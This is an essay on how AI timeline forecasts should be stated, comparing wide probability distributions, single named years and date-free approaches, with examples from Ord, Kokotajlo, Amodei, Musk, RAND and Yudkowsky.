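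Still, uncertainty about the time horizon AI must reach can't produce a range of decades by itself. In April the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo thought time horizons were doubling every four months, and that he had cut his estimate of the horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one. At a steady rate, that change brings the date forward by only about six months. Even a thousandfold error would move the date by only about ten doublings, or 40 months. To get a tail of decades, a forecaster must also think that the trend might slow down or that it might not measure what matters. Ord thinks both are possible, because companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing power at the same rate, and AGI may need new ideas that extra computing power won't supply.

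Forecasters' own revisions give some support to wide ranges. Eli Lifland's median for AGI was about 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In 2021, a range of ten years either side of 2060 would have excluded every median he has held since early 2024.

### What one number leaves out: Kokotajlo's forecast

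Ord's main example is the distribution for TED-AI that Kokotajlo published in January 2026. It is a useful test because Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI early. He led the work on *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people took as a prediction for 2027.

Kokotajlo's probability curve peaks in 2028 (the mode), but he gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would exist by then. His median was December 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. A reader who saw only one of these figures would miss how much they differ.

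| Figure | What it is | What the reader would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Mode | He thought there was a 73% chance of a later date |
| 2030 | Median | He gave a 10% chance of arrival within about a year and a 10% chance of more than about 25 years |
| 2027 | 10% date | He thought there was a 90% chance of a later date, perhaps decades later |
| 2027 to after 2050 | 80% interval | Half of the 80% lies in roughly the first four years, and there is a 20% chance of a date outside the interval |

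Ord thinks the median is often better than the mode, but he would not use either alone. In March 2026 the median was about four years away, and he expected nearly everyone who heard "4 years" to take it as "between 3 and 5 years". He also worried that if a named year passed without incident, people would dismiss the forecaster, or the whole community that shares the forecaster's concerns.

A range needs at least a median to go with it, as the last row of the table shows. That distribution is right-skewed, with arrival in 2029 far more likely than arrival in 2045, and readers can't tell this from the end points alone.

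Comparing the mode of one forecast with the median of another can also suggest a change of mind that never happened. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old mode with a newer figure based on medians, and so had exaggerated how far its dates had slipped. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It also wrote that it "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year".

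Kokotajlo's January figures are out of date. By April, his median for TED-AI had moved about a year and a half earlier, and his group's November forecast was earlier still. But even if nobody deliberately slows development, that forecast leaves a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives in 2028 or later, so it would be no easier than the January figures to reduce to a single year.

### Two points, or the 10% date

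Few people will print a whole probability curve, and a headline has no room for one. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) advises journalists and researchers to give at least two points from the distribution. He wrote this for AI Impacts, the research group behind Katja Grace's surveys, after reanalysing the 2023 answers.

He combined two questions that earlier analyses had reported separately. One was about HLMI, which is defined by tasks. The other was about when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and respondents gave much later dates for it. His combined distribution gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

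Adamczewski suggests three ways to report when experts think full automation will be feasible, depending on how much space there is. The longest gives the dates by which they put the probability at 20% (2048) and 80% (2103), and shows how much they disagreed. The middle half of the experts gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048, and between 25% and 100% for 2103. The medium version is that surveyed experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. The shortest is that experts think it "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103".

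Only the longest version separates each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. A 20% chance by 2048 could mean that every expert is unsure, or that a few are nearly certain and the rest dismiss the idea. The spread from 1% to 60% shows that opinions differ. The shortest version seems a poor choice because it has no percentages. A reader can't tell from it that experts see a one in five chance of full automation before 2048, which for many purposes is the most important part of the forecast.

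The two reported points also depend on choices made earlier in the analysis. Grace and her colleagues averaged the experts' probabilities for each year and got a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. Adamczewski's 20% date is 17 years later, partly because he included the question about occupations and partly because he took the median probability instead, which gives a more concentrated distribution. He rates his confidence that using the median is an improvement as "very low".

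In *AGI x-risk timelines* (March 2022), Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause in AGI development, argued that forecasters should lead with a single date, the year by which they see a 10% chance of AGI. He thinks AGI could kill everyone, so he treats that year, rather than the median, as the deadline for making it safe. Adapting an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he argues that if astronomers saw a 10% chance that an alien spacecraft was on its way to Earth, nobody would wait for the odds to reach 50%.

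In a comment on the post, Stefan Schubert objected to Colbourn's claim that experts were coming to agree on a 10% chance within ten years. Colbourn had relied on an estimate of more than 10% within fourteen years. He replied that this might mean a 6% or 7% chance within ten years, and that the difference wouldn't change what he did.

Colbourn (2026) repeated the proposal in *AI Risk timelines* in January and put the 10% date in that same year. He took the date from an aggregate of forecasts whose 80% interval began in 2027, which leaves about 10% for earlier dates. A commenter, fergusq, replied that the forecasts covered narrow tests, such as a mathematics exam and a video game, and that an AI could pass them without being dangerous. Colbourn answered that one system had to pass all of them, so it would be general enough to automate AI research. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, thought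 there was at most a 10% chance of AGI in 2026, and at most a 10% chance of catastrophe if it came.

Colbourn is right that a planner should often act well before the median date, but he doesn't explain why the threshold should be 10%. If p is the chance that AI arrives by a given date, L is the loss that preparation would prevent and C is the cost of preparing, then it is worth being ready by that date when

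p × L > C, or p > C / L.

A 10% threshold is right when the loss from failing to act in time would be ten times the burden of acting. Colbourn thinks the loss is human extinction, so by his own reasoning the threshold should be far lower and the deadline earlier. Someone who expects AGI to be mostly harmless would choose a higher threshold. People who agree on the probability of AGI by each year can therefore need different dates, and they can find those dates only if the forecaster publishes enough of the distribution. The 10% date also doesn't show how the remaining probability is spread over later years. Two forecasters could both give 10% by 2027, one with a median of 2030 and the other with a median of 2060.

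### Planning across presidential terms

Ord's main concern is planning, though he also cares about communication. To show the problem with a single date, he divided Kokotajlo's January distribution by US presidential term. In that distribution, TED-AI had a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, which ends in January 2029, a 35% chance of arriving in the next term, 13% in the one after that and 24% in all later terms together.

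The next term is the most likely, but a government that prepared only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. The next term would also be an odd choice for a single forecast, because Kokotajlo's most likely year, 2028, is in the current term.

A planner also has to consider costs, because some mistakes matter more than others. Suppose a government wants safeguards in place before TED-AI arrives. It can aim to have them ready at the start of the next term and do nothing useful before then, or it can hedge by paying now for some emergency measures and starting slower work that will be useful if AI comes late. The chances below are Ord's figures. The costs, which include both spending and damage, are invented for illustration.

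| Term in which TED-AI arrives | Chance | Cost if the government plans only for the next term | Cost if it hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current (until January 2029) | 28% | 100 | 40 |
| Next (2029–2033) | 35% | 10 | 20 |
| The one after (2033–2037) | 13% | 20 | 20 |
| Later | 24% | 30 | 20 |
| **Expected cost** | | **41.3** | **25.6** |

Each expected cost is the sum of the four costs, each multiplied by its chance. The plan for one date costs less in the most likely term, at 10 against 20, but its expected cost is much higher, mainly because of the 28% chance that TED-AI arrives before anything is ready. It also costs more if TED-AI comes after 2037, when the government would have to replace safeguards designed for older technology.

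The better plan depends on the costs and on the width of the distribution. With the other figures unchanged, the single-date plan would have the lower expected cost only if being caught unprepared cost less than about 44, barely more than the hedged plan's 40. A forecaster who gave the next term 90%, the current term 4% and the two later periods 3% each would expect costs of 14.5 from the single-date plan and 20.8 from the hedged plan. A forecaster that confident should plan for one date, so the argument for hedging holds only if there is good reason to be unsure.

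Ord wants planners to take late arrival seriously too, because AI would then arrive in a different world. Nobody can now predict who will be president in 2035. By then, other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. He concludes that people should be less attached to plans that rely on today's politicians and companies, and more open to ideas that could not work today.

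The same reasoning applies to one person's career. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plan to any real influence, and he sees about a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time. A book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Kokotajlo's January figures imply about a 50% chance of TED-AI within five years, which would halve the book's value. But Wiblin reports that Ord thinks a loss of 20% or even 50% hardly matters if the slow project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the quick one.

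That is true, but it depends mostly on the size of the multiplier, and few projects have one that large. Ord's own examples include Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009 that now has more than 10,000 members, and he chose it knowing that it had succeeded. His more cautious estimate in the Forethought essay is probably a better guide. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they take AI into account.

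### Whether a wide forecast is any use

Ord accepts much of the obvious complaint that a forecast of "2027 to after 2050" gives almost no information. He imagines a policymaker who finally understands Kokotajlo's distribution and says that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". The policymaker adds that it could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one in five chance that it is outside even that range. Ord calls this "a pretty good summary" of Kokotajlo's view and his own, but adds that it understates how much information the distribution contains.

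He could have defended the distribution more strongly. Both men have wide distributions, but Kokotajlo's implied about a 50% chance of TED-AI within five years, while Ord's implies about a 20% chance of transformative AI over the same period. A government could reasonably respond differently to those two figures. Kokotajlo's distribution also put 63% of the probability before January 2033, which anyone who thinks AGI is a problem for the next generation would dispute. Readers learn little from a bare pair of end points, so this complaint is a better argument for publishing more of the distribution than for choosing a year.

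More worryingly, officials may hear a wide range and choose the date that suits them. Ord expects many government ministers to do this. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as normal because the experts also think it might not erupt. The mayor is right that the volcano might not erupt, but he has ignored the credible possibility of an eruption that could destroy the town.

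Ord also rejects waiting for better evidence. He thinks the uncertainty probably won't go away until the event is very close, when governments will have time only for crude, hurried responses. Choosing to wait therefore means, in effect, relying on those responses.

These replies show that the minister would be making a mistake, but they don't make the mistake less likely. A minister who wants to do nothing can find a date far enough away to justify that in almost any wide range, such as 2103 in Adamczewski's two-point version. Colbourn's proposal avoids this problem, because a minister who hears only "10% by 2027" has no later date to choose. But the minister could still dismiss 10% as unlikely, as Ord's mayor does with 20%.

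### Whether early arrival should still get most of the work

Some people accept Ord's wide distribution but still think nearly everyone working on AI risk should concentrate on early arrival. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem and the danger will be greater, so each person's effort may count for more. It is also easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. Finally, they expect work aimed at the next few years to remain useful if AI comes late, whereas work designed for the 2040s would do little good in 2028.

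Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its authors describe as rough, examines part of this argument. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each one, the authors ask how much good a person could do if that world turned out to be the real one, which they call leverage. They leave aside how likely each world is. They separate two ways of doing good:

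- Reducing the risk that AI takes over. The benefit is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover.
- Improving the future in other ways, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The benefit is the improvement multiplied by the chance that there is no takeover.

The authors estimate that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because a very early arrival makes it more likely that a few people end up with most of the power. So cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. They think experienced researchers who can start immediately may well achieve that larger cut, but donors probably can't, because new projects need time before they can use large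 sums well.

They conclude that work against AI takeover has the most leverage if automation is 2 to 10 years away, and that researchers are suited to the early part of that period and donors to the later part. Work on improving the future in other ways probably has the most leverage if automation is more than 10 years away, because a takeover is then less likely to undo it. These results depend on rough guesses about the value of whole futures, including how much worse the future would be if authoritarian governments controlled more of it, and other people could easily choose different numbers. But the note shows that the case for focusing on early arrival is different for a researcher, a donor and someone trying to prevent a coup.

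Ord accepts part of the case for working on early arrival. He told Wiblin that such work is more concrete and more neglected, and he thinks governments do far too little of it. But he suspects that people who already specialise in AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date. He would have them divide the work so that each plausible period is covered by someone. He thinks a researcher who can achieve something this year should carry on, and an official who could reach a senior post in ten years shouldn't resign because AI might arrive first.

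## The case for naming a year

Unlike Ord's wide distribution, the forecasts of advanced AI that most people have heard name a single year, or newspapers report them as if they did. A year is easier to check, remember and act on than a range, and a detailed scenario is hard to write without one. But several of the best-known examples are actually hedged guesses, outer limits or company goals.

### Who named which year

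Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, is the clearest example of an expert who names a year. Since 1999 he has predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test by convincing human judges in conversation that it is a person. He treats that as the arrival of human-level AI. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted a much larger event, the "Singularity", for 2045. He estimated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote the book. Most definitions of superintelligence require only that an AI be much better than the best humans, and such an AI would presumably exist well before 2045.

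Anthropic's Dario Amodei named 2026 or 2027 for human-level AI in early 2025, but with very different degrees of confidence. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him saying at Davos that by then "we will have" AI that is broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things. In another January statement, which Forethought quotes, he said this was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". In February, in a statement that Anthropic published about the Paris AI summit, he gave the timeline as "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". People often quote only the first half of the February timeline, leaving out the 2030 limit.

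His later statements are looser still. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could be one or two years away or "considerably further out". A month later he put the chance of such AI within ten years at 90%, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier "almost certainly no later than 2030". A 90% chance by early 2036 means at most a 90% chance by 2030, and less if he thinks such AI might arrive in between. Either he had become less confident or he had meant something weaker by "almost certainly" than the phrase suggests.

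Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world "may be only a couple of years away" from early versions of true superintelligence, but that he could be wrong. According to Forbes India's *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028*, he also said that data centres could contain more intellectual capacity than human minds by the end of 2028. These are separate claims, because a huge number of fairly ordinary AIs could together have more capacity than humanity without any of them being superintelligent. The headline of The News' *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026) combines the superintelligence in the first claim with the date in the second, and omits the hedges in both.

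Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, whose companies also develop AI, has named the most dates.

| When he spoke | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI outperforms humans at everything | Around 2030 to 2040 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | "Probably" around the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | Perhaps the end of 2026, no later than 2027 |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than all of humanity together | "Probably" 2030 or 2031 |
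| August 2026 | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | AI will "beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

The 2024 guess comes from Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, the January dates from NDTV, and the August one from NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline*. The other two are in Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, which traces his forecasts since 2017 under a heading about how his timeline "keeps shrinking". It did shrink between 2017 and 2024, but his date for AI smarter than any one person has since slipped by one or two years. In January 2026, Musk still placed that milestone in the future, which showed that his 2024 forecast had failed.

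Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, joined them in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field "by 2030, but plausibly as early as next year". This is close to TED-AI, although his subtitle calls it superintelligence. He gives 2030 as a latest date but attaches no probability to it. His median could be 2030 if he means that arrival by then is more likely than not, but it must be earlier if he means that it is nearly certain. Forethought mentions an older post in which he was more explicit, reproducing a whole probability curve and giving 2032 as his median for AI that learns on the job as well as a person does.

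### Forecasts and targets

OpenAI's best-known date is a target. In autumn 2025 the company set two goals: an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, when someone asked Altman when AGI would happen, he replied that the term had become overloaded and then gave the second goal. A reporter for The Information called the two dates a "very specific prediction", even though Altman had warned that OpenAI might fail completely.

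A forecast is what someone believes will happen, while a target is what someone is trying to achieve. Setting a target you expect to miss can be sensible. A company that saw only a 30% chance of success by March 2028 might still choose that date because a deadline makes its staff work faster. If the automated researcher arrived in March 2027, OpenAI would have beaten its target by a year, whereas a forecaster who had named March 2028 would have been wrong by a year.

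Still, a target is some evidence about timing, because OpenAI knows its own plans and decides where its computing power goes. The strength of that evidence depends on how well OpenAI has kept to earlier targets, and on who judges that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same post reports that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is compatible with "under human direction", but an outside judge might have applied a stricter standard.

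OpenAI's target for 2028 has changed too. In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working with its own researchers. By September the company was again aiming for an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI could comfortably meet the June target and still be far from the September one.

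### Checking a forecast and its author

The best reason to name a year is that the prediction can then be shown to be wrong. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They agreed in advance on the number of judges and the length of the interviews, so there should be little dispute about who won.

Daniel Kokotajlo's record shows what a forecaster can gain from naming a year. In 2021, before he founded the AI Futures Project, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", which described the next five years of AI one year at a time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares it with events up to early 2025. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda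 that never came. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, nonetheless judged the scenario remarkably accurate, and OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it. Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, so he was a friendly judge, but he could list the errors only because Kokotajlo had given dates.

A date doesn't make a prediction easy to check if the event is vague. Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, he said this had happened at Anthropic and that people had read too much into the prediction. thezvi thinks the prediction was "clearly wrong". Musk's claim that AI will "beat all fields" will be even harder to settle, since it could mean anything from winning every benchmark to replacing every scientist.

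Ord thinks most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. The loss of credibility he fears is to some extent part of making a commitment, because a forecaster who can't lose credibility hasn't risked anything. But people who never named the year can lose credibility too, and the person who did may keep theirs. Musk's 2024 date failed by his own account, and newspapers still report each new date he gives. Naming a year makes an author accountable only if somebody keeps a record of the forecasts and readers care about it.

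Company heads also have money at stake. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, from December 2026, notes that Anthropic has just listed its shares and that OpenAI may follow in 2027. An early date for powerful AI helps justify the price of those shares and the spending behind them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) admitted to a similar worry that companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI's benefits, and that too much "talking your book", or promoting what you have invested in, is bad for the soul. Outsiders have tended to be more cautious. In late 2025 Gizmodo contrasted the company heads' dates with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which gave a 23% chance to a scenario of very rapid progress by 2030.

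Money can't be the whole explanation, though. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and still has a very short timeline, and Patel doesn't run an AI company. Amodei has also used his short timeline to argue for slower development, which wouldn't obviously make Anthropic more valuable.

A company's spending may be a better guide to its beliefs than its CEO's statements. thezvi observed that Anthropic's actions did not fully match Amodei's view that a "country of geniuses" could arrive within a few years, possibly in 2026. He also saw a good reason for the mismatch, which is that a company growing tenfold a year will go bust if it spends too far ahead of its income and growth comes slightly late. Such a company has to plan for several dates, even if its CEO thinks one is the most likely.

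### Remembering the date and acting on it

A year fits in a headline, and people can repeat it decades later, as they still do with Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045. But they tend to drop the words around it. When the podcast The Long Game introduced Patel as a guest, it quoted his sentence with "by 2030" but without "plausibly as early as next year". Patel had already made the same cut in his subtitle, and he made it again eleven days later. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) calls superintelligence by 2030 "a wild claim" and doesn't repeat the possibility of an earlier date in its introduction. That possibility was probably the more important part of his sentence for anyone planning safeguards.

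A date can also prompt action by showing that another process will take too long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argues that powerful AI is likely if current trends continue for another year or two, while Congress can take several years to act. Only the early end of Ord's range of 3 to 100 years conflicts with the pace of Congress, so a legislator could easily conclude from it that there is no hurry. The AI Futures Project reasoned the same way as Amodei in November, writing that if the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is coming in 2027, a pause or a substantial slowdown is "incredibly urgent".

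Naming a year risks leading people to plan for that year alone. Zvi thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, but he also rejects any plan that assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. He worries that some people have begun to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as a possibility.

A warning may also fail to come true because people acted on it. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Amodei warned in September that without a slowdown, AI could within six to twelve months be capable of leading a swarm that takes over the internet. If companies slow down and nothing happens by September 2027, critics who already call such warnings hype will have another example, and Amodei will have no way to show that he was right. He stated the condition, but people quoting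 him can drop it as easily as any other qualifier.

### Why a detailed scenario needs a date

*AI 2027* describes month by month how AI might automate its own development. In the August 2026 AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He said a vague statement is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to dispute or build on, even if it is unlikely.

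The cost of detail is easy to calculate. The authors had to say what goals their fictional AIs would develop, and Lifland recalls giving their choice a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Suppose the year had a 20% chance of being right and the two were independent. The chance that both were right would be

0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, or at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%,

and every further detail would lower it.

Nor can the authors make a scenario realistic by choosing the most likely event at each step. Lifland's example is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any given month the likeliest outcome is that nothing does, so a writer who always chose it would never include an upheaval. But over the thirty months from the middle of 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one is

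1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%.

Lifland thinks the authors should probably have included more such events, though critics would then have had more unlikely details to attack.

A scenario this specific needs real dates, because how many chips a company owns, how far behind China is and who is president all depend on the year. Counting from an unnamed "year one" would have meant leaving much of this out.

Dates are hard to change once a story depends on them. When the group began writing in 2024, Kokotajlo's median was about 2027. By publication in April 2025 it had moved to 2028, but the story kept its original dates. Lifland says changing the year would have taken a great deal of work. Astral Codex Ten gives the same reason and a better one, that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year. Alexander, whose own median was later, suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one in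 which AI advances faster than in about four out of five possible futures.

Readers could hardly have guessed this from the title, which Lifland thinks helped focus attention on 2027. The authors wrote two endings partly because they feared a single one would make them look overconfident, but superintelligence arrives at about the same time in both.

After METR's report in November 2026, Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", as Zvi reports. The group had kept 2027 partly for convenience, and that year now looks to the group like a better estimate than the later medians that replaced it. This doesn't justify leaving old dates in place, since nobody knew in April 2025 which way the evidence would move.

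### Attaching a probability to the year

Nobody can properly score a forecast that gives only a year, because "2027" might mean a 90% chance or a 40% one. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance of TED-AI before 2028, another gives 40%, and it doesn't arrive by then. The first person gave that outcome a 10% chance and the second gave it 60%, so it was six times as likely on the second person's view. If both had said only "2027", a reader would have no reason to trust either more than the other.

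Adding a probability therefore strengthens the argument from checking, at least over a series of forecasts, but weakens the argument from commitment when the probability is near 50%. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 is useful, but neither outcome would embarrass the group much. A forecaster takes a real risk only with a probability near 0% or 100%. By that standard, the boldest part of Amodei's February 2025 statement is "almost certainly no later than 2030", which people leave out. That claim would count heavily against him if 2031 began without powerful AI, while "possibly by 2026 or 2027" is compatible with any outcome.

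Naming a year can still prompt action when the forecast includes a probability. An official who hears "a 35% chance before 2028" can weigh that chance against the cost of preparing, whereas "2027" alone can only be believed or disbelieved. Colbourn's 10% date is a forecast of this kind. A scenario can also keep its year and state the odds beside it, but the odds need to be prominent. *AI 2027* gave numerical forecasts in a side panel and in its supplements, and many people still took the title as the prediction.

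Adding a probability does least to help people remember a forecast accurately, because headline writers can drop the number along with the other qualifiers. It also doesn't remove a company head's conflict of interest. Someone who would name an earlier date to please investors could just as easily raise a probability from 30% to 60%, and nobody could detect the exaggeration without many such forecasts with clear outcomes.

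## The case for giving no date

Some researchers would rather start with a question other than when AI will reach some level. Others doubt that anyone can answer that question well enough to be useful, whether with a range or a single year. Their reasons have little in common, and they also disagree about what to do instead.

### Preparing for several futures

In a RAND study, Sarma and colleagues advise officials to stop asking when AGI will arrive and instead ask "how should we prepare for a range of possible AI futures?" They borrow the method from defence planning. A war over Taiwan needs a full plan even if it is unlikely, and planners write one without first agreeing on its probability. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and would be hard to handle, especially without preparation. An official can therefore use a forecast of AGI by 2030 as a scenario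 without believing it.

They rate specific dates as low in reliability, because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI and small changes in a model's assumptions can greatly change the date it gives. They rate trends in computing power and investment as much more reliable. They also call the difference between 2027 and 2030 "of limited operational consequence" for officials. But that difference is decisive for a programme that takes three years to build, and their claim is hard to reconcile with their own warning that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time if AGI comes very soon.

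Another complaint is that officials rarely learn from forecasts how their own choices would affect the outcome. An official who is told that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a new policy would lower that chance to 10% or leave it unchanged. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different level of investment or a new diplomatic agreement.

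Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving, and the industry then built its shared plans around it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. An early date for AGI could attract money and talent that bring AGI closer, or provoke regulation that delays it. A late date could make people complacent. But a shared date can also help people coordinate work on safety, so Sarma and colleagues don't conclude that forecasters should keep quiet.

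### Triggers instead of dates

Rather than tie every policy to one date, they match each kind of policy to the evidence that should prompt it.

| Policy | When to act | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When AI demonstrates a dangerous capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it |
| Research, talent and computing infrastructure | Continuously, whatever the timeline | These take years to pay off, and stopping and restarting is costly |
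| Jobs and training | When employment, wages or productivity change | Officials can measure these effects, though they must build the support systems beforehand |

Their two examples of triggers are AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help and AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind their longer-timeline scenarios.

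These triggers call for a reassessment, and Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what it means once AI crosses it. These difficulties are a fair reason for flexibility, but flexibility also makes the triggers weak. A minister can hold a reassessment and decide to wait as easily as pick a comfortable late date from a wide range.

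The 50% trigger is also hard to observe from outside, because AI companies hold most of the useful data on how much of their research AI does. Their employees' impressions may also be wrong. In a METR trial of early-2025 AI tools, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to develop standard internal measures they could later share with regulators.

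### Why Yudkowsky declines to name a year

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, is sceptical of both dates and triggers. He explained his doubts about triggers in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which begins with a 1968 experiment. Groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room, and five of the eight groups did nothing. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

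Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm removes this fear, since everyone knows everyone else has heard it. He expects no such signal for AGI because people can always dispute what an achievement means. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it showed that AI had improved, but also that chess was easier to automate than many people had thought. If he is right, AI could pass both of RAND's triggers while experts still argued about whether anything important had happened.

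Yudkowsky also doubts that experts can see a breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. If leading researchers could be so wrong, he argues, people who know less have even less chance of getting the date right. He concludes that people can rarely predict the timing of such developments with confidence more than a year or two ahead. He picked these examples because the experts were wrong, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

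Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, gives a more technical reason. He was criticising a report that Ajeya Cotra had written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which used the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need. In his view the date depends on three things. Let H(t) be the computing power available in year t, K(t) what researchers know about building AI by then, and R(K) the computing power they would need with that knowledge. AGI becomes possible in the first year when

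H(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Forecasters can plot the growth in available computing power and extend the line. But they have no good measure of knowledge about how to build AI, and they know almost nothing about how much computing power human-level AI would require, an amount that falls as that knowledge grows. Not knowing either one is enough to make the date worthless. Yudkowsky thinks that averaging several estimates of the required computing power doesn't help if they all rest on the same mistaken comparison with biology.

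Eliezer Yudkowsky calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He fears that any probabilities he put into words would be less accurate than his intuitions, and he thinks timelines are bad for people's mental health. But he admits that he behaves like someone whose median is well before 2050. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, he has also bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds, though not entirely seriously, that the world will end by 2030.

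Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that a timeline centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Yudkowsky, who had wanted to throw out the whole model, was therefore probably right that its timeline was too late. But Alexander also credits Cotra with predicting the current AI boom, and says that most of the people who challenged her assumptions turned out to be wrong. Her 10% date has aged much better than her median, and an official who had used it to prepare for 2031 would have little to regret.

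Yudkowsky's position has changed little since. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, he and Nate Soares, his co-author on a book about the dangers of AI, compare the problem to predicting the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have said that the first would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it can be easy to predict that a technology is coming but hard to predict when.

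### Whether better dates would change anything

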